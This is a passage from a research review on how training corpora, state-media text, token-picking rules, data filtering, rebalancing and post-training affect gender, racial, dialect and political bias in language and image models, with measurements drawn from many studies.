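The fourth study tested this prediction. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that raters saw both in one language and did not know which had been written in Chinese. For 70 questions about China, nine raters chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When language models judged the answers about China, the figure ranged from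 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern in 952 real users' questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its main language. They asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in that language and in English. The lower a country ranked for press freedom, the more the models' answers in its own language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. The pattern held in most cases when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English. They later repeated the phrase-completion, two-language and 37-country studies with the newest models and confirmed the results.

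In these last three studies, the researchers chose the language of each question, so they can show that the language changes the answer. They did not control the companies' training data, so several things other than that data could explain the difference.

Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China than English speakers do, without any government involvement. Training Llama 2 on ordinary web pages also made its answers more favourable, which partly supports this explanation. But censorship makes government influence hard to separate from citizens' own views, because deleting criticism makes the remaining text more favourable even if private citizens wrote all of it. Developers can filter out scripted articles, but filtering can't restore missing criticism.

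Post-training could produce a similar gap. A company may use more examples in English than in other languages, or hire raters whose political views differ by language. The effect was weaker after training on Chinese question-answering examples, which shows that post-training can change the size of the gap. But post-training does not easily explain why the gap varies with press freedom across 37 countries, unless companies' treatment of languages also happened to vary with press freedom.

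Company policy is a strong explanation for models made in China. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. In a separate comparison, Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the questions about China, in both languages. The two-language audits tested models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, so Chinese regulation is unlikely to explain their results. However, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region affects its training data, supported languages and moderation rules all at once, and that outsiders can hardly separate these influences in a closed model.

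A model might also be more positive or vaguer about everything in languages it knows less well, including those of several countries with little press freedom. To check this, the researchers asked about the United States in each of the 37 languages and generally did not find the same pattern, which suggests that a difference in tone is not the whole explanation.

Government influence on the training text explains all of these results better than any single alternative. But the studies cannot show how much of the gap in a particular commercial model comes from scripted articles, censorship or post-training. To measure that, a company would have to retrain its model without the suspect text.

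State media can also influence a model's answers through retrieved text, without changing the model's parameters. Li and colleagues gave models retrieved articles from a country's state media before asking about territorial disputes, and the answers moved towards that country's claims. Because the experiment changed the retrieved text directly, it is causal evidence of this influence.

### Tracing one answer to its documents

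Retraining can test a suspected cause, but someone investigating a single answer, such as a false claim about a drug, must first find the training documents that might have caused it. Text matching searches the corpus for documents that share words with the question and the answer. A common method, BM25, gives more weight to rare words, so a match on "herpetologists" counts for more than a match on "study".

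Nadkarni and colleagues tested whether the documents that BM25 finds affect a model's accuracy. For each of several hundred multiple-choice questions from the science test SciQ, they replaced about 1,000 of the best-matching documents and repeated the stretch of training. The smaller model's accuracy on these questions fell from 89.8% to 48.3%, where always choosing the same option would give about 25%. They also tried a neural method that represents questions and documents as vectors and looks for similar ones. Replacing the documents it selected lowered accuracy only to 59.4%. BM25 probably found more of the useful documents, although the BM25 run also replaced nearly twice as much text.

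Even the highest-scoring documents often lack the answer. In several tests, the team used GPT-5 to check whether the top 20 documents for each question contained enough information to answer it correctly. Between 9.8% and 61.3% did, depending on the test and the search method. For the question of what herpetologists study, one high-scoring page compared amphibians with reptiles but, according to GPT-5, did not give the answer. Word matching also misses documents that express a fact in different words, and it cannot detect an answer that the model pieced together from several pages.

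Influence functions try to estimate the effect of retraining without doing it. Suppose a developer gave document z slightly more weight in training. The parameters would shift a little, and the probability of the answer a would change with them. To a first approximation, the change in log p(a) is proportional to

I(z, a) = ∇log p(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

Here ∇log p(z) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the document more probable, and ∇log p(a) is the same for the answer. If the two directions are similar, learning the document also makes the answer more likely. H is a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse accounts for some parameters being easier to change than others. For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, which is too large to compute in full, so researchers who apply the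 method to pretraining have to approximate it.

Nadkarni and colleagues mention two findings that limit confidence in these estimates. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues found that influence methods sometimes identified relevant documents no better than BM25. In 2025, Chang and colleagues found that such methods can give high scores to documents that do not state the fact. Those scores may still be correct, because a document can help a model learn a fact without stating it. In the experiment with ParaRel, the models lost the chosen facts completely only when the team also removed documents that mentioned just one of the two names. Retraining without the highest-scoring documents would show whether they helped the model learn the fact.

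Both methods score documents one at a time, so they are better at tracing a rare claim than a widespread skew. In the earlier example, "she" follows "the nurse said that" in 80 of 100 sentences. Deleting one of the 80 lowers its share only from 0.8 to 0.798, so each has almost no influence on its own, although together they produce the skew. Finding the cause of such a stereotype requires changing many documents at once, as the pronoun experiments did. Both methods also require the training corpus, and influence functions require the model's parameters, so outside researchers cannot use them on most commercial models.

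## Whether models repeat or enlarge the skew in their data

The pronoun experiments show that training text affects a model's bias, but not whether that bias is smaller than, equal to or larger than the skew in the text. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that cleaner data will probably not be enough, because studies typically find larger effects in model outputs than in the training data. Yet pretraining loss is lowest when a model reproduces the corpus frequencies exactly, which suggests that models should repeat the skew rather than enlarge it. Both can be true, because the rule for picking tokens also affects the output and because testers can compare outputs with the wrong part of the corpus.

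### Measuring the change from corpus to output

A common measure of amplification compares women's share of the outputs about each occupation with their share in the corpus:

amplification = (1/n) Σ (G_o − T_o)

Here n is the number of occupations, G_o is the percentage of outputs about occupation o that refer to women, and T_o is the corresponding percentage in the training corpus. If women appear in 30% of the corpus sentences about carpenters and 20% of the outputs about them, carpenters contribute −10 points. A negative average means the model reduces women's average share below its level in the corpus.

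Opposite changes cancel out in this average. Suppose women's share falls from 30% to 20% for carpenters and rises from 70% to 80% for librarians. Both stereotypes have grown, but the average is zero. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, avoid this by measuring each share's distance from an even split:

amplification for one occupation = |G_o − 50| − |T_o − 50|

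This gives +10 for both occupations, but it does not show which gender lost ground.

### Women in 220 occupations

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How far can bias go?*, applied the first measure to OLMo 7B, an open model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 Dolma documents and looked for sentences containing both the occupation and a gendered word such as "she" or "him". The base model continued 23 openings, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", 50 times each under four rules for picking tokens. Two instruction-tuned versions of the model received similar prompts. The team discarded texts with words for both genders or neither.

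In the corpus, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. "Homemaker" had the highest women's share, at 84.8%. Women's share was on average 8.52 percentage points lower in the base model's outputs than in the corpus. It was lower in 21 of 22 occupational sectors, six of which appear in the table.

| Sector | Distance from an even split in the corpus (points) | Distance in the outputs (points) | Change in women's share (points) |
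|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 37 | 43 | −7.29 |
| Management | 30 | 35 | −5.77 |
| Installation and repair | 27 | 40 | −14.10 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 9 | 20 | −12.59 |
| Personal care and service | 8 | 2 | −5.63 |
| Cleaning | 2 | 4 | +2.69 |

The distance from an even split also grew in 21 sectors, so the result does not depend on the choice of formula. The exception was personal care and service, where women were the majority in the corpus and the model brought the shares of men and women closer together. The model therefore mainly shifted the shares generally towards men, which enlarged the skew because men were already the majority in most sectors.

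Compared with US labour statistics, the corpus already had too few women, and the base model's outputs had fewer still. The model thus moved away from the corpus, from the real workforce and from equal treatment at once. (The instruction-tuned versions moved the other way and raised women's share above the corpus level.)

Thaler and colleagues also report a strong correlation between women's share of each occupation in the corpus and in the base model's outputs. The model could still amplify the skew, because correlation measures only whether the two shares rise and fall together. If a model lowered women's share of every occupation by ten percentage points, its outputs would still correlate perfectly with the corpus.

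### How the rule for picking tokens enlarges a skew

A system can enlarge a skew without any change to the model. Most systems pick tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature, T:

p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, so if the model gives "he" 0.7 and "she" 0.3, about 70% of texts contain "he". A temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers to give 0.49 and 0.09, and dividing each by their sum gives a split of about 84/16. As the temperature approaches zero, the system always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), and the split becomes 100/0. The pronoun programs that Rudinger and colleagues tested also had to choose one answer, which may be why they never predicted a female manager.

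Thaler and colleagues generated texts using four rules for picking tokens, two that set the temperature (at 1 and 0.7) and two that discard unlikely tokens before picking one. In the base model, the rule and the type of prompt together explained only 2.2% of the variation in women's share. The shift towards men appeared under all four rules, including a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded, where the system picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. The rule therefore cannot be the source of the shift, so either the model's probabilities already favoured men more than the corpus did, or the comparison with the corpus was unfair.

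The result does not show that the rule is harmless in general. A temperature of 0.7 moves a 70/30 split only to 77/23, and the team did not test greedy decoding. They also used a regression to look for a change in women's share across all occupations, but a low temperature lowers that share in mostly male occupations and raises it in mostly female ones.

An average can hide a loss of variety in a model's responses to the same prompt. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had the chat model Qwen2.5-7B write stories about people in 60 occupations. The main character was a woman in 78.6% of stories at a temperature of 1 and in 81.7% with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Greedy decoding produces the same story whenever the prompt is the same, so someone who repeatedly asked for a story about a plumber would get a main character of the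 same gender each time.

Temperature matters little when a model is already almost certain, since a 99/1 split can hardly become more extreme. This may partly explain why *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that temperature, varied between 0.2 and 1.0, had no overall effect on the sex that four chat models assigned to patients. At 0.5, all four labelled every psychiatry case female and every cardiology case male. Near-even choices are more sensitive, and a 51/49 split becomes 60/40 at a temperature of 0.1. *SPAGBias* (2026) reports such a widening in one DeepSeek model, although temperature had little effect on most of the models it tested. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) found disproportionately large differences between groups when GPT-2 used greedy decoding, but this result is based on only one text per prompt.

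The rule has a much larger effect in diffusion language models, which start from a blank text and fill in the words over several steps. Che and colleagues found that one of them, LLaDA, gave a woman a 66% probability of being the main character of a story about a manager, but its default rule produced a woman in only 21% of stories. Under this rule, the model proposes a word for every blank at each step and keeps the most probable proposals, so a less likely pronoun is more often discarded and drawn again. The team estimated that this multiplies the odds of the likelier option by about 2.3, which would reduce a 40% probability to 22%.

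That effect alone would have made female managers more common, because a woman was the more likely option. But LLaDA fills in the words it is most confident about first, and these tended to make a male character more likely before any pronoun appeared. The researchers tested this on prompts for which the model had little preference between men and women. They let the model begin stories in different orders and then finish them all in the same random order. Men were the main characters in 69% of the stories when the model began with the words it was most confident about, and in 49% when it began in random order.

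### Adding stereotypes to Wikipedia text

The kind of model may also affect how much skew it learns. Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, compared transformers with n-gram models, an older type that predicts a word by counting which words followed the same short sequence in the corpus. They trained 81 n-gram models and 162 small transformers on about 1.5 million Wikipedia sentences. They added either all or a third of a set of 1,000 stereotyped sentences, written by GPT-4o, to some of the training sets. The full set made up only 0.07% of the text.

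The test used 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. A model's bias score was the share of pairs in which it gave the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 0.5 means no overall preference. The n-gram models' scores rose by only about 0.5% to 1%. In a comparison of selected designs, the small transformers' average score rose from 0.433 without the added sentences to 0.483 with a third of them and 0.524 with all of them. The transformers' scores probably rose more because an update to a transformer also affects similar contexts, while a sentence changes an n-gram model's counts only for the exact sequences in that sentence.

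This is some evidence that the same text can affect two kinds of model differently, but it is weak evidence of amplification. The small transformers went from mildly preferring the less stereotyped sentences to having almost no preference. Larger transformers with the GPT-2 design did not become more biased, as their average fell from 0.513 to 0.491. The choice of Wikipedia text also mattered at least as much as the added stereotypes. Without those additions, transformers with standard attention averaged 0.34 when trained on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 0.47 when trained on a 2020 copy.

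Kabir and colleagues also mixed the 1,000 stereotyped sentences with only 1,000 neutral ones. The scores stayed low even though half of the text was stereotyped. They passed 0.5 only when the team added far more neutral text. A low score can therefore mean that a model has learned too little language to pick up the stereotype.

### How much of the bias co-occurrence predicts

Researchers have estimated how closely bias in image models follows simple counts in the training data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender of about 200 million people in a public collection of captioned images. For more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor" and "client", they calculated women's share of the images whose captions contained the word. They also measured gender bias for the same words in models trained on this or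 similar data. A straight-line prediction from women's share accounted for roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in bias, both in CLIP, which matches images with text, and in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

The 60% to 70% figure measures how well a straight line predicts the models' bias from the skew in their data, not how much of the bias the data cause. If a model doubled every word's distance from an even split, it would enlarge the skew, but a straight line would still predict its bias perfectly. The unexplained part could come from errors in the gender labels, from amplification, or from indirect associations, in which a word appears with a second word that appears mostly with men. Allowing for a curved relationship improved the prediction by only one to three percentage points.

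Word counts also leave some bias in language models unexplained. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) tested 28 models on sentences whose words had minimal association with either gender in pretraining data, and the models behaved fairly on only 9% to 41% of them. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), the model's probabilities contradicted the direction of the word counts in 21 of 32 comparisons. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in notes on Black patients as in those on white patients, yet the model gave words of this kind a lower probability for Black patients. This does not prove that the model learned the text wrongly, because a word's count over whole documents can differ from its frequency in the particular sentence the model has to complete.

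### When prompts differ from the training text

The same problem can make a model that only reproduces a skew appear to amplify it. Seshadri and colleagues showed this by using Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images of people in 62 occupations, from prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with training images whose captions named the occupation. For engineers, women appeared in 25% of the training images but only 10% of the generated ones, which is 15 percentage points of amplification by their formula.

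Captions often state a person's gender, especially when it is unexpected. They did so for 68% of female mechanics but 30% of male ones. Among the training images of engineers, women made up 40% where the caption mentioned gender and 10% where it did not. The prompt did not mention gender either, so a model that had learned perfectly how captions relate to images would show women in 10% of its pictures of engineers, as Stable Diffusion did.

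Prompts and captions can also differ in meaning. "President" in a caption may refer to the head of a company or a basketball club, but the model generated heads of state for the prompt "a photo of the face of a president". The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for all occupations, first using captions that were closer to the prompts and then using the captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
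|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure exaggerates how faithful the model is, because more than half of the captions state the person's gender and the model nearly always followed them. The 2.05 figure is fairer, but the model had trained on those captions and may have partly reproduced memorized images. For ordinary prompts, 4.35 is the best estimate. Mismatched text therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the amplification first measured, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

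The change from corpus to output for one occupation is the sum of three parts:

G − T = (C − T) + (P − C) + (G − P)

T is women's share in all corpus text about the occupation, and C is their share in the corpus text that resembles the prompt. P is their share when the system picks tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, and G is their share in the actual outputs. C − T is the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues identified, P − C is the difference between the model's probabilities and the text that resembles the prompt, and G − P is the effect of the token-picking rule. For engineers in Stable Diffusion, the mismatch is −15 points and the other two differences add up to zero.

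In the study by Thaler and colleagues, G − P is zero at a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded, so the shift towards men must come from the other two parts. Some mismatch is likely because the prompts never mention gender, whereas the corpus count includes phrases such as "the female plumber" and sentences like "The surgeon told her to rest", in which the woman is a patient. Both raise women's share in the corpus for mostly male occupations, so a model that described the workers exactly as the corpus does would still have a negative score. Neutral, approving and critical prompts gave similar results, but this does not rule out the mismatch because none of them mentioned gender.

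Writers' habit of mentioning a person's gender when it is unexpected cannot explain the whole pattern. In mostly female occupations, this habit would raise men's share in the corpus and make the outputs look more female by comparison. Cleaning fits this prediction, but in personal care and service, women's share was 5.63 points lower in the outputs than in the corpus. The model may lean towards men in general, or sentences about hairdressers and beauticians may mention many female customers, which would raise women's share in the corpus.

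Krestnikov's mathematics experiment avoided this mismatch because its test problems had the same form as its training problems. When half of the training solutions followed one false rule, the small models in the experiment repeated the skew without enlarging it. Researchers could make a similarly close comparison for occupations in OLMo 7B by counting only Dolma sentences in which the pronoun refers to the worker and no other word indicates the worker's gender.

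## What filtering, rebalancing and post-training remove, and what they leave

Developers can try to reduce a skew by deleting documents, rewriting the text they keep, labeling its source, training the model further or altering its internal vectors while it runs. Most studies judge a remedy by one kind of test, and a model can do well on that test while the same skew still affects its other answers.

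### Filtering documents

A filter for harmful text deletes sentences that contain listed words or that a classifier scores above a threshold. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested whether such filtering makes a model less biased. They trained small models on the BabyLM corpus, 100 million words of speech to children, children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and similar text. Classifiers labelled 3.39% of its sentences toxic or hateful.

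Deleting those sentences clearly lowered the model's bias score, which averages two tests of how often a model favors a stereotyped sentence over its counterpart. It also made the model slightly worse at grammar and general knowledge. When the team deleted the same number of harmless sentences instead, performance fell as much but bias fell less, so the toxic content itself contributed to the bias. In another run, Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the toxic sentences in milder language. This preserved performance but barely reduced bias, possibly because Llama introduced its own biases.

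Filters for harmful text also remove mentions of some groups more than others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* used Wikidata to identify the gender and origin of people named in samples of Common Crawl. A word list like C4's removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A classifier that the Allen Institute for AI used to clean Dolma, the corpus of the first OLMo, removed 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the filters target sexual content, and "pornographic actor" was the occupation they removed most often among Western women. Even so, filtering leaves fewer mentions of women, whom men already outnumbered by more than three to one in these samples. Filters can also remove some dialects more than others, as Deas and colleagues found for African American Language.

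The choice of classifier matters too. Only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged also crossed the threshold of a classifier that The Pile's developers had used. The BabyLM result may therefore depend on which sentences its classifiers selected.

### Swapping and rebalancing terms

Toxicity filters don't remove ordinary sentences about a nurse and her patients. Counterfactual data augmentation balances such sentences by adding a copy of every sentence that contains a gendered word, with the gender swapped. In the earlier nurse example, this turns 80 sentences with "she" and 20 with "he" into 100 of each, so a perfect learner gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5. This achieves equal treatment, but the probability of "she" is then 35 percentage points below the real share of women among nurses. Mechanical swaps can also create factual errors, such as calling Marie Curie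 "he".

Trhlik and colleagues applied this method to the whole BabyLM corpus, making it about 59% larger. The model learned some grammar more slowly but nearly caught up, and its bias no longer grew as it had in the original run. Duplicating an equal number of random sentences caused the same loss of performance but reduced bias only a little, so most of the benefit came from the balance between the genders. A more elaborate method, which uses a language model to randomly change references to gender and race throughout the corpus, reduced bias further and slightly improved performance.

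These controls matter because bias scores tend to rise with performance. The correlation was 0.83 across nine BabyLM models and 0.75 across 16 standard models.

The main attraction of the BabyLM models is that one training run takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. To test whether a BabyLM model could stand in for BERT, Trhlik and colleagues applied existing debiasing methods to trained versions of both and compared the changes in bias and performance. The changes agreed closely, with a canonical correlation of 0.98. This statistic uses the weighting of bias and performance that makes the models agree best, so with only a few methods to compare, it probably overstates the agreement.

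It is uncertain whether the results carry over to current chat models. BERT is far smaller than these models, and neither BERT nor the BabyLM model was built to write long answers. The team recommends that developers use small models to find promising methods, then test those methods on larger ones. The pronoun-swap retraining of OLMo 2 suggests that changing gendered words also reduces bias in a seven-billion-parameter model, but it does not show that the effect would be as large as in the small models.

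Labelling sources is a milder intervention because it leaves the text unchanged. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, tagging reliable text greatly reduced the damage that junk did to stored facts, but they did not test stereotypes. Tagging also requires knowing where the text originated. Most of the copied state-media text in the Chinese corpus was collected from other sites, so tags based on web addresses would mark it as ordinary web text.

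### Post-training and the gender of invented workers

The first step of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. If a model's outputs simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data, this step would move them towards the frequencies in those examples. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tests this on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which was possible because its developers published the training data and a checkpoint after each stage.

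They compared the base model with three later checkpoints. The first came after supervised fine-tuning on about 2.1 million examples, the second after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each checkpoint wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompt gave the person's occupation and whether they had attended university, but not their gender. They generated 9,600 stories at four temperatures and used another language model to identify each worker's gender. In a second set of 9,600 stories, whose prompts stated the gender, the classifier's answer matched the stated gender 90.5% of the time.

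The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that a worker is female with the same odds in the base model. The odds are the probability that the worker is female divided by the probability that the worker is male. The last two columns of the table show what each ratio would mean for an occupation in which the base model made 50% or 5% of the workers female.

| Stage | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Starting from 50% | Starting from 5% |
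|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% | 11% |
| Preference optimisation | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% | 13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% | 14% |

All three checkpoints assumed a female worker more often than the base model did. The evidence that each stage raised the rate further is weaker, because the intervals overlap widely. The base model also needed a differently worded prompt because it does not reliably follow instructions, which could explain part of the increase from the base model to the first checkpoint.

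Post-training raised women's share across occupations, but the stereotyped ranking of occupations persisted. With all four checkpoints pooled, the odds that a worker was female were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist and 7.40 times as high for a nurse, but only 0.016 times as high for a mechanic and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. Pooled figures cannot show whether the ranking changed between checkpoints, but Gadhia and colleagues also plotted the rates for each checkpoint separately, and the male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have female workers.

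The fine-tuning data do not explain this rise in any simple way. They contain 2.41 million female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2.24 million male ones. A model that assigned gender in proportion to these words would make about 52% of its characters female, which is odds of 1.08 to 1. Most of the 15 occupations appear mainly with men in the data, so a model that copied those associations would have shifted towards male workers in most occupations. Instead, the odds of a female worker more than doubled.

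The data could still be responsible, though less directly. The team found the gender associated with each occupation by classifying the users' requests in the fine-tuning examples, but fine-tuning normally teaches a model to produce the answers. If the answers contain stories with many female characters, the classification would have missed them.

Preference optimisation, moreover, is not designed to copy frequencies. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, its loss is

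L = −log σ(β [log (p(a) / p₀(a)) − log (p(b) / p₀(b))])

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage, β is a positive constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Suppose "she" appears in 45% of preferred answers and 40% of rejected ones, and "he" appears in the rest. Training can then make "she" more likely even though "he" is more common in both groups.

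Thaler and colleagues found this kind of pattern in the preference data for OLMo 7B Instruct, a post-trained version of the first OLMo. Men outnumbered women in both the preferred and the rejected answers, but the average imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). The researchers suggest that this difference increased the number of women in the model's output. Nobody has confirmed this by retraining the model on different pairs.

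### When a correction goes too far

A fix for bias overcorrects when it pushes a model past its target. OLMo 3's base model already overrepresented women in nearly all of 84 occupations compared with US labour statistics. Post-training widened this gap in all but the most male-dominated of the 15 occupations in the main study.

The base version of the first OLMo, by contrast, produced a smaller share of women than the workforce has. The two models were trained on different corpora, but the tests also differed. Gadhia and colleagues' prompt for the newer base model included a statement that the story would fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity, while the prompts for the older model only began a sentence about the worker. The difference in results is therefore weak evidence that the newer corpus contains more women.

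Raising women's share in every sector can reduce the skew in one and create it in another. In OLMo 7B Instruct, the distance from an even split between women and men fell from 38 percentage points to zero in protective services, such as policing, but rose from 2 to 37 points in healthcare support. The average over all occupations fell from 35 to 25 points, so the new skews are not visible in it.

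Models can also describe male and female characters differently, which counting characters doesn't reveal. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, OLMo 3's base model wrote slightly more varied stories about women than about men. Post-training increased the variety of stories about men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after supervised fine-tuning and statistically indistinguishable from zero at the two later stages. Stories about women ended up roughly half a standard deviation less varied than stories about men. Post-training also made portrayals of both genders less positive, with a smaller drop for women.

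### Bias that appears only in indirect tests

Raters can easily notice gender in a story. Such overt bias appears when a prompt names a group or asks about it directly. Covert bias appears when the prompt contains only an indirect cue, such as a dialect, and post-training has reduced it less.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues demonstrated the difference in 2024 with the matched guise, a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear a similar message in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. The team gave language models tweets in African American Language and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, then measured how probable various adjectives were as descriptions of the writer. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that most of the models associated African American Language with adjectives more negative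 than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The same models were comparatively favourable when the prompt named the race. Neither larger models nor training on human feedback reduced the covert bias, and human feedback widened the gap between the results for dialect and for named race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) adds that this gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

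Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same covert bias. Abdullah and Orji tested ten open models on 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, and asked about the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective they computed

q(adjective) = log p(adjective | dialect) − log p(adjective | Standard American English)

averaging the logarithms over the adjective's tokens. A positive q for "risky" means that the dialect made that word more probable. All ten models associated African American Language and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige, did better than the American standard for tenants but worse as the relationship became closer. The models therefore seem to respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to its association with Black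 speakers. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them, and the test measured probabilities rather than decisions about housing.

One reason post-training leaves this bias in place may be the reward model, which predicts human judgments during reinforcement learning. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a finding that reward models often score text in African American Language lower and are on average 4% less accurate on it. Training a chat model to maximize such a reward model's scores could reinforce the bias.

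In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), post-trained models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated the African American Language versions more negatively, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialects in the prompt widened the gap further, whereas naming the race had helped. This may be because a dialect label does not prompt the caution about race that models learn in post-training, but the study did not test this explanation. The effect of showing tweets side by side was inconsistent across other versions of Llama.

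The team then fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the average gap for some traits when the models scored one tweet at a time, but not consistently when they compared tweets directly. A developer who tests only single tweets could therefore approve a model that still ranks people by dialect.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, report that post-training can increase bias on an indirect measure. With explicit prompts, they asked Llama 3 70B whether it agreed, for example, that "black" is related to "revolver". The share of biased answers fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% after post-training. With implicit prompts, they asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". The base model paired "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time and the post-trained model 91.4%, compared with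 50% for random pairing.

The increase depends on the double meaning of "black" and "white". The post-trained model's score was almost unchanged, at 93.6%, when the prompt said that the words were colours, but fell to 38.5% when the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake. Tests of the internal vectors in a smaller Llama 3 model also suggested that post-training made it represent the words as colours. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model's safeguards fail to activate when it does not represent the subject as race. Their result supports this explanation better than the claim that post-training strengthened stereotypes about Black people, because the colour black has its own negative associations.

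### Whether reasoning before the answer helps

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to detect that a question involves a stereotype. In the word-association test by Apsel and Jones, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.1 but not Llama 3.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score barely changed with reasoning, from 0.519 to 0.491. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.413 without reasoning and o3 scored 0.130 with it, but other differences in how the two models were trained may explain the gap.

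Reasoning helped most with stereotypes that are easy to recognise, such as those linking race to guilt or gender to careers. It made no significant difference for skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that a double meaning can hide the subject from a model's safeguards.

Apsel and Jones also tested words with no connection to social groups. "Cause" is neutral but often appears near words for bad things, while "restore" often appears near words for good ones. Models associated words like these with the good or bad things they tend to appear near, and reasoning did not reduce the effect. Reasoning therefore does not seem to make models rely less on co-occurrence in general. More likely, it helps some models apply the norms about social groups that they learned in post-training.

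Longer reasoning does not always improve a model's answers. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied the written reasoning of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models on questions about people from different social groups. Some questions lacked the information needed to answer them, so the correct choice was "unknown". The two Qwen3 models gave a wrong answer that matched a stereotype in only 0.72% of cases. The strongest predictor of such answers was overthinking, in which a model repeatedly doubts itself and returns to the same options. Overthinking may not cause the bias, since a confusing question could produce both. The written reasoning also may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

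When the models were prompted to use only the given facts and to beware of bias, Qwen3-14B's error rate on questions without enough information fell from 1.30% to 0.16%. But its error rate on questions that contained the answer rose from 11.06% to 29.15%, mostly because it now chose "unknown".

### Steering and editing a finished model

Steering changes the vectors inside a model while it processes a prompt. Sun and colleagues used it to make Llama 3 8B treat "black" and "white" as races. They took the vectors for both words from the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them into the word-pairing prompts, which reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in early layers and had little effect in later ones.

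They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that used the two words in a racial sense. This lowered the figure to 42.4%, somewhat below an even split. But when the fine-tuning changed all layers, the model failed to choose an answer in 16.8% of responses on tests of explicit bias, up from 0.7%. Sometimes this happened even when the prompt contained enough information to answer. Changing only the early layers reduced biased pairings just as much and left 3.7% of responses without an answer.

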